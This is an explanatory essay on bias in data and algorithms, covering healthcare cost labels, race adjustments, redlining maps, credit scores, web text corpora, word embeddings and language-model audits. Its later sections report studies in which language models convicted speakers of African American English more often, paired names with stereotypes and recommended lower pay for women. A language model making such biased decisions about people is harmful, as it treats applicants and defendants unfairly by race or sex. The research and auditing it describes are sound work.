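Suppose a hospital spends $2,500 a year per condition on white patients and $2,000 on black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a black patient with five will both cost $10,000, so an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will give them the same score. More data might bring a poor forecast closer to $10,000, but it would not move the sicker patient up the list. In symbols, the algorithm roughly satisfied

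E[cost | score, black] = E[cost | score, white]

while

E[illness | score, black] > E[illness | score, white]

A developer who checked only the first line, a standard test for bias, would have found little wrong.

Everybody in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel or take time off work, that many black patients distrust doctors, and that doctors may treat black patients differently. The researchers could not tell how much each factor mattered. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if they were getting care late.

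To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No software could be guaranteed to achieve that, because the swaps used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

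The researchers then trained three models that differed only in the label. Avoidable spending here means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
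| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The algorithm's maker had a reasonable argument for using total spending, since the programmes exist partly to save money. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on ordinary care. Even a hospital that cared only about money should therefore have preferred the second label, which would also have admitted more black patients.

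The third label, a count of conditions, may still understate how ill black patients were. A condition usually enters the file only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9).

Human review did little to correct the algorithm. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9%.

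The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the maker and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Later work suggests that a hospital can find such a problem without millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three labels in only 1,024 patients and identified the least biased. Someone still has to think of alternative labels and collect them. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) cites studies that found a different fault in other medical models. Models of intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks worked less well for poorer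 patients. The paper also notes that there is no agreed way to test for such bias routinely.

### Family histories of cancer

Insurers record spending for all their patients because they have to pay the bills. Records of family history are less reliable, because a doctor may not ask and a patient may not know. If a form lists no relatives with cancer, the patient may have none, or nobody may have found out.

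Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, examined family history of bowel cancer in a survey of 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States. Among black participants, 5.9% reported a relative with the disease, compared with 8.4% of white participants, and black participants were more likely to say they did not know. But a slightly higher proportion of black participants developed bowel cancer over the next ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

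After adjusting for age, the odds of developing bowel cancer were 1.74 times as high for white participants who reported a family history of it as for those who did not. For black participants the ratio was 0.98, so reported family history did not help predict which of them would get the cancer.

The researchers trained one model without race and another that could use race and give family history a different weight for each group.

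| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a reported family history on a white person's odds | × 1.26 | × 1.80 |
| Effect of a reported family history on a black person's odds | × 1.26 | × 1.02 |
| Effect of being black on the odds, if no family history is reported | none | × 1.38 |
| Black share of the half of participants at highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The first model had to use one weight for everybody, which was too low for white participants and too high for black ones. It also underestimated black participants' risk overall. Using race corrected both errors and would have put more black people forward for screening.

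The second model ranked participants slightly better than the first. The first model gave a random participant who developed cancer a higher risk than a random participant who did not 60.6% of the time, and the second model did so 61.3% of the time.

Zink and colleagues call under-reporting an important reason why family history predicted so little for black participants, but rough arithmetic suggests it can't be the main one. Suppose a family history multiplies everyone's risk by 1.74. If some histories are missing, the group with none on record will include a few people at higher risk, which narrows the gap slightly. To bring the ratio down even to 1.29, the upper end of the study's range for black participants, nearly half of those with no recorded history would have to have one. Other possible explanations are that some of the reports were wrong, or that people who knew their relatives'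 diagnoses also got better care.

The model can correct the weight without anyone knowing the reason. But the general increase of 1.38 probably put most of the extra black participants in the high-risk half, because only 7% of all participants reported a family history. Zink and colleagues attribute that increase to several causes, including access to screening and where people live, so race is a proxy for things the survey did not measure well.

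### The case for removing race from medical formulas

Many doctors want to remove race from such formulas. Their best-known example is a formula that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. It raised the result for black patients by about 16%, on the theory that black Americans have more muscle and therefore produce more creatinine. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) argues that the adjustment delayed diagnoses and made patients wait longer to qualify for a transplant. In the United States, a patient can usually start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A white patient with an unadjusted result of 18 would qualify, but the adjustment would raise a black patient's result from 18 to 20.9, too high to qualify.

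Doctors have raised similar objections to lung tests that used a lower standard for normal lung function in black patients. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023), an American Thoracic Society panel decided that race should no longer affect how doctors interpret these tests, because lung disease was going undiagnosed in black patients.

Some objections apply even when the formula is accurate. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) describes the worry that such formulas judge individuals by the average of their group, much as Los Angeles did when it charged women more for their pensions. Another worry is that including race in a formula makes a social category look like a biological one. But leaving race out can make predictions less accurate, and minority patients may suffer most from the errors.

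It makes more sense to judge a race adjustment by whether it brings the estimate closer to something measured reliably than by whether it gets black patients more care, which is a poor rule for a formula meant to measure kidney function. Zink and colleagues had cancer diagnoses to check against, partly from state registries, and their result held when they defined the outcome in other ways.

Using race can do harm when the label is biased. If a hospital spends $2,500 per condition on white patients and $2,000 on black patients, a model that predicts spending from the number of conditions alone will correctly score a black patient with five conditions above a white patient with four. If the model also uses race, it will predict lower spending per condition for black patients and give both patients the same score.

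Better measurement can sometimes remove the need to choose whether to adjust for race. In 2021 Lesley Inker and colleagues tested kidney formulas that leave out race, and the most accurate of these used blood levels of both creatinine and cystatin C. Similarly, a clinic might have less need to adjust for race if it helped patients find out about their relatives' illnesses.

### How redlining worked

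People usually blame two federal agencies for spreading redlining, as the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) notes. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought and refinanced more than a million mortgages to help people keep their homes. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured lenders against losses on new mortgages, which made it safer for banks to lend a large share of a house's price and let borrowers repay over many years.

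Between 1935 and 1940, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) mapped 239 cities with the help of local estate agents and appraisers, grading each neighbourhood from A (safest for lenders) to D (riskiest). Its parent agency's manual compared a B neighbourhood to a 1935 car, still good but not what people bought if they could afford a new one. A C neighbourhood was becoming obsolete or faced "infiltration of a lower grade population", and in a D neighbourhood this had already happened. In Tacoma, Washington, the form for one D area stated that it might have received a higher grade if not for its black and immigrant residents.

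A low grade or a refusal of insurance could affect a neighbourhood for decades. Suppose a family has saved $1,000. If a bank will lend 80% of the price, they can buy a $5,000 house, but if it will lend only half, they can afford a $2,000 one. With fewer buyers, prices fall, and owners who can't borrow put off repairs, which lowers prices further. Families who can't buy keep renting and have no house to leave to their children. A grandchild who applies for a loan today may have less in the savings column, as in the invented loan file, even if no lender has ever seen a HOLC map.

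### Did the maps cause the damage?

It is hard to tell how much of this the maps caused, because the D areas were already poor. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) compared people in 149 cities who lived a few blocks apart on either side of a boundary. These neighbours differed before the maps existed, so the researchers also looked at similar boundaries that HOLC had not drawn. In another test, they used only HOLC boundaries that seemed to have little reason behind them, such as a line that merely closed off a shape on the map.

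They found that a lower grade reduced home ownership, house values and rents in later decades. From 1950 to 1980, the maps could account for 15% to 30% of the gaps between D and C areas in home ownership and the black share of residents, and 40% of the gap in house values. Along the boundaries between C and B areas, the maps could account for about half of the gaps in home ownership and house values. Hardly any black people lived in C or B areas when HOLC drew the maps, so the harm was not confined to black neighbourhoods.

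Many of the effects faded after 1970, perhaps because of new laws against discrimination in housing and lending. House prices today may therefore reflect the maps less than people often assume. But prices can recover without compensating the families who sold cheaply or never bought. These estimates track neighbourhoods, so they don't show what happened to those families.

Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023), in *The HOLC Maps*, argue that the maps mostly recorded disparities that already existed. They studied nine of the ten largest US cities, where more than 95% of black homeowners lived in D areas. In 1930, at least five years before HOLC's first map, house prices were already 9% lower just inside the future D areas than just across the line in C, and the differences between the two sides grew during the 1930s.

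Fishback and colleagues found that black D areas were worse off than white ones. If the mapmakers had often marked down good neighbourhoods because black people lived there, the black areas should have been better off. The researchers also found signs that black households clustered just inside the D boundaries, as if the mapmakers had drawn some of the lines to include them. To remove the effect of this clustering, they moved households from C to D in their data. They concluded that bias in drawing the maps explained only 4% to 20% of the concentration of black households in D areas. Most of those households lived too deep inside poor districts for a small change in the line to affect them.

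This estimate is compatible with the figures of 15% to 40%, because Fishback and colleagues measured how much bias went into the maps, while Aaronson and colleagues measured the maps' later effects. A map that accurately described a neighbourhood's poverty in 1937 could still have made the neighbourhood poorer by 1960 if lenders used the map to refuse loans there.

Fishback and colleagues also doubt that the maps had such effects. If the estate agents were good at predicting which neighbourhoods would decline, the boundaries that HOLC drew were different from the ones it did not draw, however similar they looked in the census. Few lenders may have seen the maps either. HOLC made only six copies of the full city reports that contained them, and it had nearly finished lending before it started the survey. (Aaronson and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to find out how many lenders used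 them, though one Chicago estate official did write that he hoped to "borrow" a map when its keeper was not looking.)

The best evidence against the forecasting objection comes from smaller cities. HOLC limited its maps to cities of at least 40,000 people, so Aaronson and colleagues compared cities just above and just below that size. Home ownership, house values and rents fell in the mapped cities relative to the others, and nothing similar happened at made-up cut-offs such as 25,000. An estate agent's skill at predicting a neighbourhood's future cannot easily explain this pattern. But the comparison provides little evidence about the largest cities, which Fishback and colleagues studied.

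The evidence against the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) is better than the evidence against the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC). *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) found that from the start the FHA did not insure mortgages in the poor urban neighbourhoods where most black city-dwellers lived. The FHA used its own data and methods, and its pattern of insurance changed little after HOLC drew its maps. HOLC lent widely in those neighbourhoods, and in 1940 black households held 4.5% of its mortgages, compared with 2.6% of other lenders'.

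Many black families were already living in segregated, run-down areas before the HOLC maps were drawn, partly because of racial clauses in deeds and discrimination by employers and estate agents. HOLC grades do not separate these causes, so a present-day lender could not remove the effects of housing discrimination from its records just by adjusting for the grades.

### Thin credit files

Credit bureaus have little data on people who have never had a loan. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used US credit records for 50 million people to study how much this matters in mortgage applications. Lenders have no mortgage repayment records for applicants they rejected, so the researchers checked whether applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

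Researchers measured a credit score's accuracy by the chance that it ranks a random applicant who keeps up with payments above a random one who defaults. That chance was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by income than for the rest. The scores were therefore noisier for these groups, which is different from being too low on average.

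Blattner and Nelson tested whether a biased formula caused the gap in accuracy, since scoring companies are not allowed to use race and a single formula might fit the majority best. They built their own models, with up to 219 pieces of information about each applicant. Training separate models for each group did little to narrow the gap, and neither did giving the smaller group more weight in a shared model.

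Differences in the credit files accounted for more of the gap in accuracy between minority and other applicants, roughly half of it. Accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have defaulted before, which made their future payments harder to predict. Much of the rest of the gap was among people who had never defaulted, perhaps because some groups have less stable incomes and a first default is harder to foresee.

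Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. Blattner and Nelson built a model of the mortgage market to estimate what better information would do. In the model, lenders combine a noisy credit score with whatever else they know about an applicant. Making the scores equally precise for both groups raised the approval rate for minority applicants by 8 percentage points and closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase came from fewer rejections of people who were good risks.

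When a group's credit scores are noisy, fewer of its members stand out as good risks, as in Phelps's model of statistical discrimination. This lowers the group's approval rate if the cutoff is above the group's average score, as it must be here if lenders approve only 35% of applicants.

Low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points from equal precision, partly because more precise scores also identified high-risk applicants whom lenders had been approving. The estimate for this group is also less reliable. The results for both groups depend on assumptions such as perfect competition between lenders and noise that follows a bell curve.

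The remaining half of the gap for minority applicants came mainly from differences in the risk of default. Discrimination by employers can also make it harder to repay a loan, so these differences are not a measure of anyone's character.

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 25 million people, found that missed payments played a larger role. By age 25, 69% of black adults had a payment at least 90 days late on their record, compared with 31% of white adults. Differences in income over more than a decade explained only 30% of the racial gap in repayment. Where people grew up seemed to matter more, and children who spent longer in counties where people repaid their debts were more likely to repay their own.

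Their results also show why people can disagree about which way credit scores are biased. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of black people and 47% of white people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years. By that test, black borrowers' scores were too high. But among people who did not fall behind, black people's scores were on average 71 points lower than white people's, which suggests that black borrowers' scores were too low. If two groups repay at different rates, no score can pass both tests unless it predicts repayment perfectly.

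Bakker and colleagues suggest that thin credit files may themselves result from early missed payments, because lenders then stop offering credit. They also cite research in which adding more account information widened the gap between black and white people's scores. This is a good reason not to expect better data to equalize average scores, but it does not refute Blattner and Nelson, because more precise scores could lower black people's average and still help more black borrowers who repay reliably to qualify for credit.

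A person also needs credit to build a credit history, so one refusal can lead to another. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (2026), young adults' records typically start to diverge over small debts, such as unpaid phone or utility bills sent to debt collectors. Phone and utility companies often do not report on-time payments, so a young person can damage a credit record by missing one of these bills more easily than they can build one by paying them all.

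## Texts, images and the language models trained on them

Banks and hospitals keep records of people to make decisions about them. Most people who write novels, news reports or forum posts have no such purpose, but companies train language models on their writing, and employers use some of those models to read job applications. Text can record attitudes more directly than an arrest log or a hospital bill, because people sometimes write down what they think of other groups. What a model learns also depends on who gets to write, whose papers an archive keeps, and which web pages programmers discard.

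### What gets into the text

Havens, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, studied the catalogue descriptions that help readers find material in a Scottish archive. One entry says that Susan Binnie Anderson, a doctor born in 1898, "found it difficult to keep her medical career going" as a young married woman with two small children. The wording implies that marriage and children naturally made her career difficult, and it leaves out what employers expected of mothers and whether her husband had the same trouble. A program that searched for offensive words would miss this because the entry contains no insult. Havens and colleagues accept that some readers will see bias here and others won't. They also note that archives have collected too few records about women.

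Web pages go through a different kind of selection. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages from April 2019 that Google researchers used to train a model called T5. Computers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages in a sample. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria had 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. (A Nigerian newspaper may rent space on an American server, so these figures probably understate how much Nigerians wrote.)

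The makers of C4 also deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting those words. In a sample of the deleted pages, only about 31% were on largely sexual topics, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted.

The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. One reason is that a word that is a slur from one speaker can be ordinary from another.

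The list explains only part of the shortage. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished collection, and restoring the pages the list deleted would raise that to only about 0.11%. Earlier filters had already cut the collection from 1.1 billion pages to 395 million, and Dodge and colleagues did not measure how those filters affected different dialects. It may also be that few people use the dialect on web pages, or that the program that sorted the pages missed it because it was trained on tweets.

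### Measuring associations between words

Researchers first measured stereotypes in large collections of text by using word embeddings. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, so that words that appear in similar contexts, such as "coffee" and "tea", get similar lists. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two lists by treating each as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

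In 2017 the computer scientists Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used embeddings to adapt the Implicit Association Test to text. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes their Word Embedding Association Test as the most popular measure of bias in embeddings. It starts with a word *w* and two sets of words, *A* and *B*, such as male words and female words. The association of *w* with *A* rather than *B* is

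*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

The test then compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*:

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y* together

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which *X* contains two technical jobs and *Y* contains two caring or teaching jobs.

| Word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | *s* |
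|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Programmer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The means are 0.15 and −0.20, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.19, so *d* is 0.35 / 0.19, or about 1.8. To check whether this could be due to chance, the researcher divides the same words between *X* and *Y* in every other way and counts how often the result is as large. Four words allow only six divisions, including the original, so a serious test needs more words.

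Caliskan and colleagues tested embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and typically white American names were closer to pleasant words than typically black names were, with an effect size (*d*) of 1.41. This can't be compared with effect sizes from tests on people, because it describes differences between words. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) confirmed the result for black and white names using larger lists of emotional words, but found no clear difference between men's and women's names.

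It is less clear what the text version has in common with the Implicit Association Test, which times people so that they have little chance to choose their answers. A writer can choose every word. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the text version mixes explicit and implicit bias. An openly racist essay and an unthinking turn of phrase can both move a name closer to the unpleasant words.

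The method is more reliable as a tool for historians. Nikhil Garg and colleagues, in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), trained separate embeddings on American text from different decades. The association between women and particular occupations changed along with women's share of the jobs. Words such as "barbaric" and "cruel" were among those closest to Asian surnames in the 1910s, but by the 1990s "passive" and "sensitive" had replaced them, so some stereotypes weakened while others grew. The embeddings reflect only what authors and publishers put into print, and Chinese Americans had little say in that in 1910.

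### Associations that match the world and associations that distort it

*Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes how Caliskan and colleagues also compared the embeddings with US labour statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with women correlated at .90 with the percentage of its workers who were women. For example, the text reflects the fact that most nurses are women.

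The association between women and youth, however, does not match the ages of working men and women. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work, but women looked younger than men in Google image results for occupations and other social roles. In service and production industries, working women were older than working men in every census year the researchers checked, yet the women in Google's images looked younger than the men.

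The same pattern appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, social roles that were more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of .87. "Chairman of the board" was at the older, male end and "intern" was near the other. Eight other language models gave similar results.

| Association | What one can compare it with | Result |
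|---|---|---|
| Women and nursing | Share of nurses who are women | Matches |
| Women and youth | Ages of working men and women | Distorts |
| Black names and unpleasant words | Nothing, because it is a value judgement | Can be neither accurate nor inaccurate |

Some images show a real gap in an unusual population. In photographs on the film site IMDb, actresses were on average 6.5 years younger than actors, according to their recorded birthdays and the dates of the photographs. The photographs accurately record whom the film industry employs and publicises, but they are misleading when a model or a person generalises from actresses to women as a whole.

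Distorted images can affect people's beliefs. In an experiment with 459 Americans, Guilbeault and colleagues asked some participants to search Google Images for occupations and upload a picture of each. When people uploaded a picture of a woman, their average guess for the age of people in that occupation was 1.75 years lower than the control group's. When they uploaded a picture of a man, it was 0.64 years higher. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so part of this difference may come from what they already believed.

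An accurate association can still lead to discrimination. A recruiter's model that scores a male nurse lower because few nurses are men treats him according to a group average, as Los Angeles treated its female employees when it set their pension contributions.

### From the text to the output

Few studies have directly tested whether a model's stereotypes come from its training text. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a model built on T5. Each question mentioned two people of different ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver, without giving any relevant information. Of the 15 ethnicities, "Jewish" received some of the most favourable answers and "Arab" some of the least. In C4, the web text used to train T5, 73.2% of the emotional words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 points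 fell to 4.5 in articles from the New York Times, and there was no gap in articles from Al Jazeera.

This is suggestive, but with only two groups, the difference in the text had an even chance of being in the expected direction. Comparing all 15 would have been more informative. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. Even a causal link would not show that the writers disliked Arabs. A reporter who covers a war in Iraq will put words like "killed" and "bomb" near "Arab" whatever they think of the people there.

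A stronger test is to change the training text and see how the model changes. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) introduced a way to estimate how removing documents would alter the result of an association test, and applied it to Wikipedia and the New York Times. Researchers can use it to find the articles that contribute most to a stereotype. This would be much harder for a large commercial language model, partly because companies seldom publish all their training text.

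A model can also acquire a bias that was not in its training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models assign jobs to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models still came to favour some groups for some jobs, because they relied too much on early results and tried too few alternatives.

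### What attitude and act could mean for a model

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then usually train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to make it more helpful and less offensive. The question of whether such a model is prejudiced could be about the opinions in its answers, the associations that indirect tests find, or its decisions about people.

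Lin and Li's (2025) survey, *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, groups word associations, generated texts and decisions together as tests of implicit bias. This is convenient for a survey, but it does not separate attitudes from acts. A model that recommends rejecting a black applicant has already done what an attitude test is supposed to predict.

The opinions in a model's answers are a poor guide to any lasting attitude. A novelist can ask a model for a bigot's speech and then for a reply to it, and the model can write both fluently. Developers also train models on how to answer questions about race and sex, so a good answer may show little more than that the training worked for that kind of question.

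### The dialect experiments

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice against accents by asking people to judge recorded speakers of two dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to written text. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also used unpaired tweets in each dialect. None of the prompts mentioned the speaker's race.

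For each text, the researchers measured how likely a model was to describe the speaker with particular adjectives. In the matched pairs, the association between an adjective *x* and the dialect is the average of

log [*P*(*x* | African American version) / *P*(*x* | standard version)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.7. A score of zero would mean the dialect made no difference.

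They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. For three of the older model families, the five adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In surveys from 1933 and 1951, Americans had put the same three among their top five adjectives for black people. When the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, the newer models produced much more favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant". The table shows how favourable the top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

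| | Asked openly about African Americans | Given only the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trained without human feedback | 0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5, trained with human feedback | 1.05 | −1.03 |

The open answers improved a lot, while the small change in the dialect test was not statistically significant. (GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in other ways too, so human feedback may not account for the whole improvement.)

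The experiment by Hofmann and colleagues shows that training changed GPT-3.5's answers to one kind of prompt and left its answers to another kind much as they were. They suggest that developers knew about open racism and trained against it, but had no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. Their statement that the training "obscures the racism on the surface" comes close to likening the model to Merton's reluctant conformist, who hides a dislike for fear of the law, but the experiment doesn't show that the model has a hidden dislike.

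The models also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models' conviction rate was 68.7% for defendants who used African American English and 62.1% for those who used standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, the models chose a death sentence rather than life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

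The trials are useful, although no court decides cases this way, because a tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of anything and so gives no legitimate reason for a difference. The job results are harder to interpret, since black Americans do hold fewer prestigious jobs on average, and a model could pick that up from accurate statistics. Such statistics cannot explain why a model would choose the word "stupid". The researchers also tried Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard English did not adequately explain their results.

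The resemblance to the 1930s is surprising because most of the training text was recent. T5, one of the models in the experiment, was trained on C4, and Dodge and colleagues estimate that about 92% of C4's pages date from 2011 to 2019. (They dated pages by when the Internet Archive first saved them, so an old book put online in 2012 counts as new.) T5 could therefore have learned the old stereotypes mostly from twenty-first-century writing. Hofmann and colleagues mention web users who parody the dialect as one possible source, but they did not trace the adjectives to particular texts.

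### Models that pass direct tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with ordinary bias tests, which GPT-4 passed easily. In one of them, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information to decide between two people. They then gave eight models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or labels after each, such as Julia or Ben. The score is

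bias = *N*(*s*<sub>a</sub>, *X*<sub>a</sub>) / *N*(*s*<sub>a</sub>) + *N*(*s*<sub>b</sub>, *X*<sub>b</sub>) / *N*(*s*<sub>b</sub>) − 1

where *N*(*s*<sub>a</sub>) is the number of words paired with Julia, *N*(*s*<sub>a</sub>, *X*<sub>a</sub>) is how many of those are stereotypically female, and the terms with *b* are the equivalents for Ben. The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype every time, 0 if it shows no pattern, and −1 if it reverses the stereotype every time.

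In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1. In another, it paired "girl" with five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two arts subjects, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Across 33,600 prompts, the researchers found bias, on average, for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

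The perfect score for race may partly reflect associations with the colour black, which English speakers link to mourning and bad moods even when they aren't talking about people. The bias was strongest for the words "black" and "dark", weaker for African names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. The names are probably better evidence about race than the colour words.

The researchers also asked the models to make decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a black and a white candidate, then recommended one as an executive and the other as a secretary. GPT-4 more often made the white candidate the executive. It also tended to put Ben in charge of a management workshop and Julia in charge of a wedding workshop. Again, the decisions were biased in 19 of 21 cases, though less strongly. The models gave no decision in about 20% of the tests.

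GPT-4's answers were less biased when the researchers described only one person and asked a yes-or-no question than when it had to compare people. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying humanities 100%. A model may therefore look fair when it judges applicants separately but still give the better job to the white applicant when it has to choose between them.

*Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which explicit and implicit tests of bias often gave different results, and in which methods that reduced explicit bias did not necessarily change implicit associations.

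### Do indirect tests predict a model's decisions?

The Implicit Association Test predicts people's discrimination poorly, with an average correlation of about .10 in the largest meta-analysis. Bai and colleagues report a stronger relationship for GPT-4. Each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If prompts with a score of 0 led to such a decision 50% of the time, prompts with a score of 1 would do so about 73% of the time. With equal numbers of prompts at each score, the correlation would be about .23, more than double the human figure, though it would be lower if the scores varied less.

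This result depends heavily on the study's design. The decision task closely copied the word task, so a model that had just paired Ben with "management" then had to choose who should run the management workshop. Ajzen and Fishbein found that human attitudes also predict actions better when the two match. Bai and colleagues also put both tasks in a single prompt, so GPT-4's word pairings were part of the text it was continuing when it made the decision. It may have stayed consistent with them. People who take an Implicit Association Test don't usually see their answers again when they later interview someone.

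The comparison with people is also inexact, because human studies test whether people with higher scores discriminate more, while this analysis looked at one model on many occasions. Comparing different models would be closer to comparing different people, and the test did less well there. Larger models had higher word scores, but model size had no clear relationship with how biased the decisions were.

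Finding no bias in one test also did not mean that the other would find none. The word test showed no bias for Asian and Hispanic names, but in the decision test the models still steered people with those names towards lower-status jobs. The decision test found no significant bias for Buddhism or body weight, although the word test did.

Tests on embeddings have an even weaker record. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues published a paper on the subject titled "Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias". Bai and colleagues found that embeddings predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than its word pairings did, but they had to use embeddings from other OpenAI models because GPT-4's were not available.

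An indirect test can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts a person's if the test closely resembles the decision task, but there is little evidence that it does so in general. Such predictions are also less necessary for models, because a researcher can send a model the same résumé a thousand times under different names, but cannot make a manager reconsider one application that often.

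### Language models as recruiters

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with the method Kline and colleagues used in their experiment on large US employers. Each model screened more than 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. The table compares three OpenAI models with the employers.

| Who screened the applications | Racial gap in callbacks |
|---|---|
| Large US employers (Kline and colleagues) | 2.1 points in favour of white names |
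| OpenAI model from 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| OpenAI model from 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of black names |
| OpenAI model from 2026 | No significant gap |

The match between the employers and the 2023 model is probably a coincidence, but the change since then extends beyond OpenAI's models. Every model from 2024 or later either favoured black applicants, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, or showed no significant racial gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or treated the sexes alike.

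This is good evidence that a language model need not reproduce the hiring discrimination of the society that wrote its text. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* does not treat the reversal as a success, because a model that favours black applicants also treats people differently by race. An overall gap of zero wouldn't prove that a model is fair either, because it could favour men for some jobs and women for others, and these preferences could cancel out, as they did across Kline and colleagues' companies.

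Other audits suggest that the result depends on what the model has to decide. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés, and some were up to three times as likely to hire them. But the models recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar for a man.

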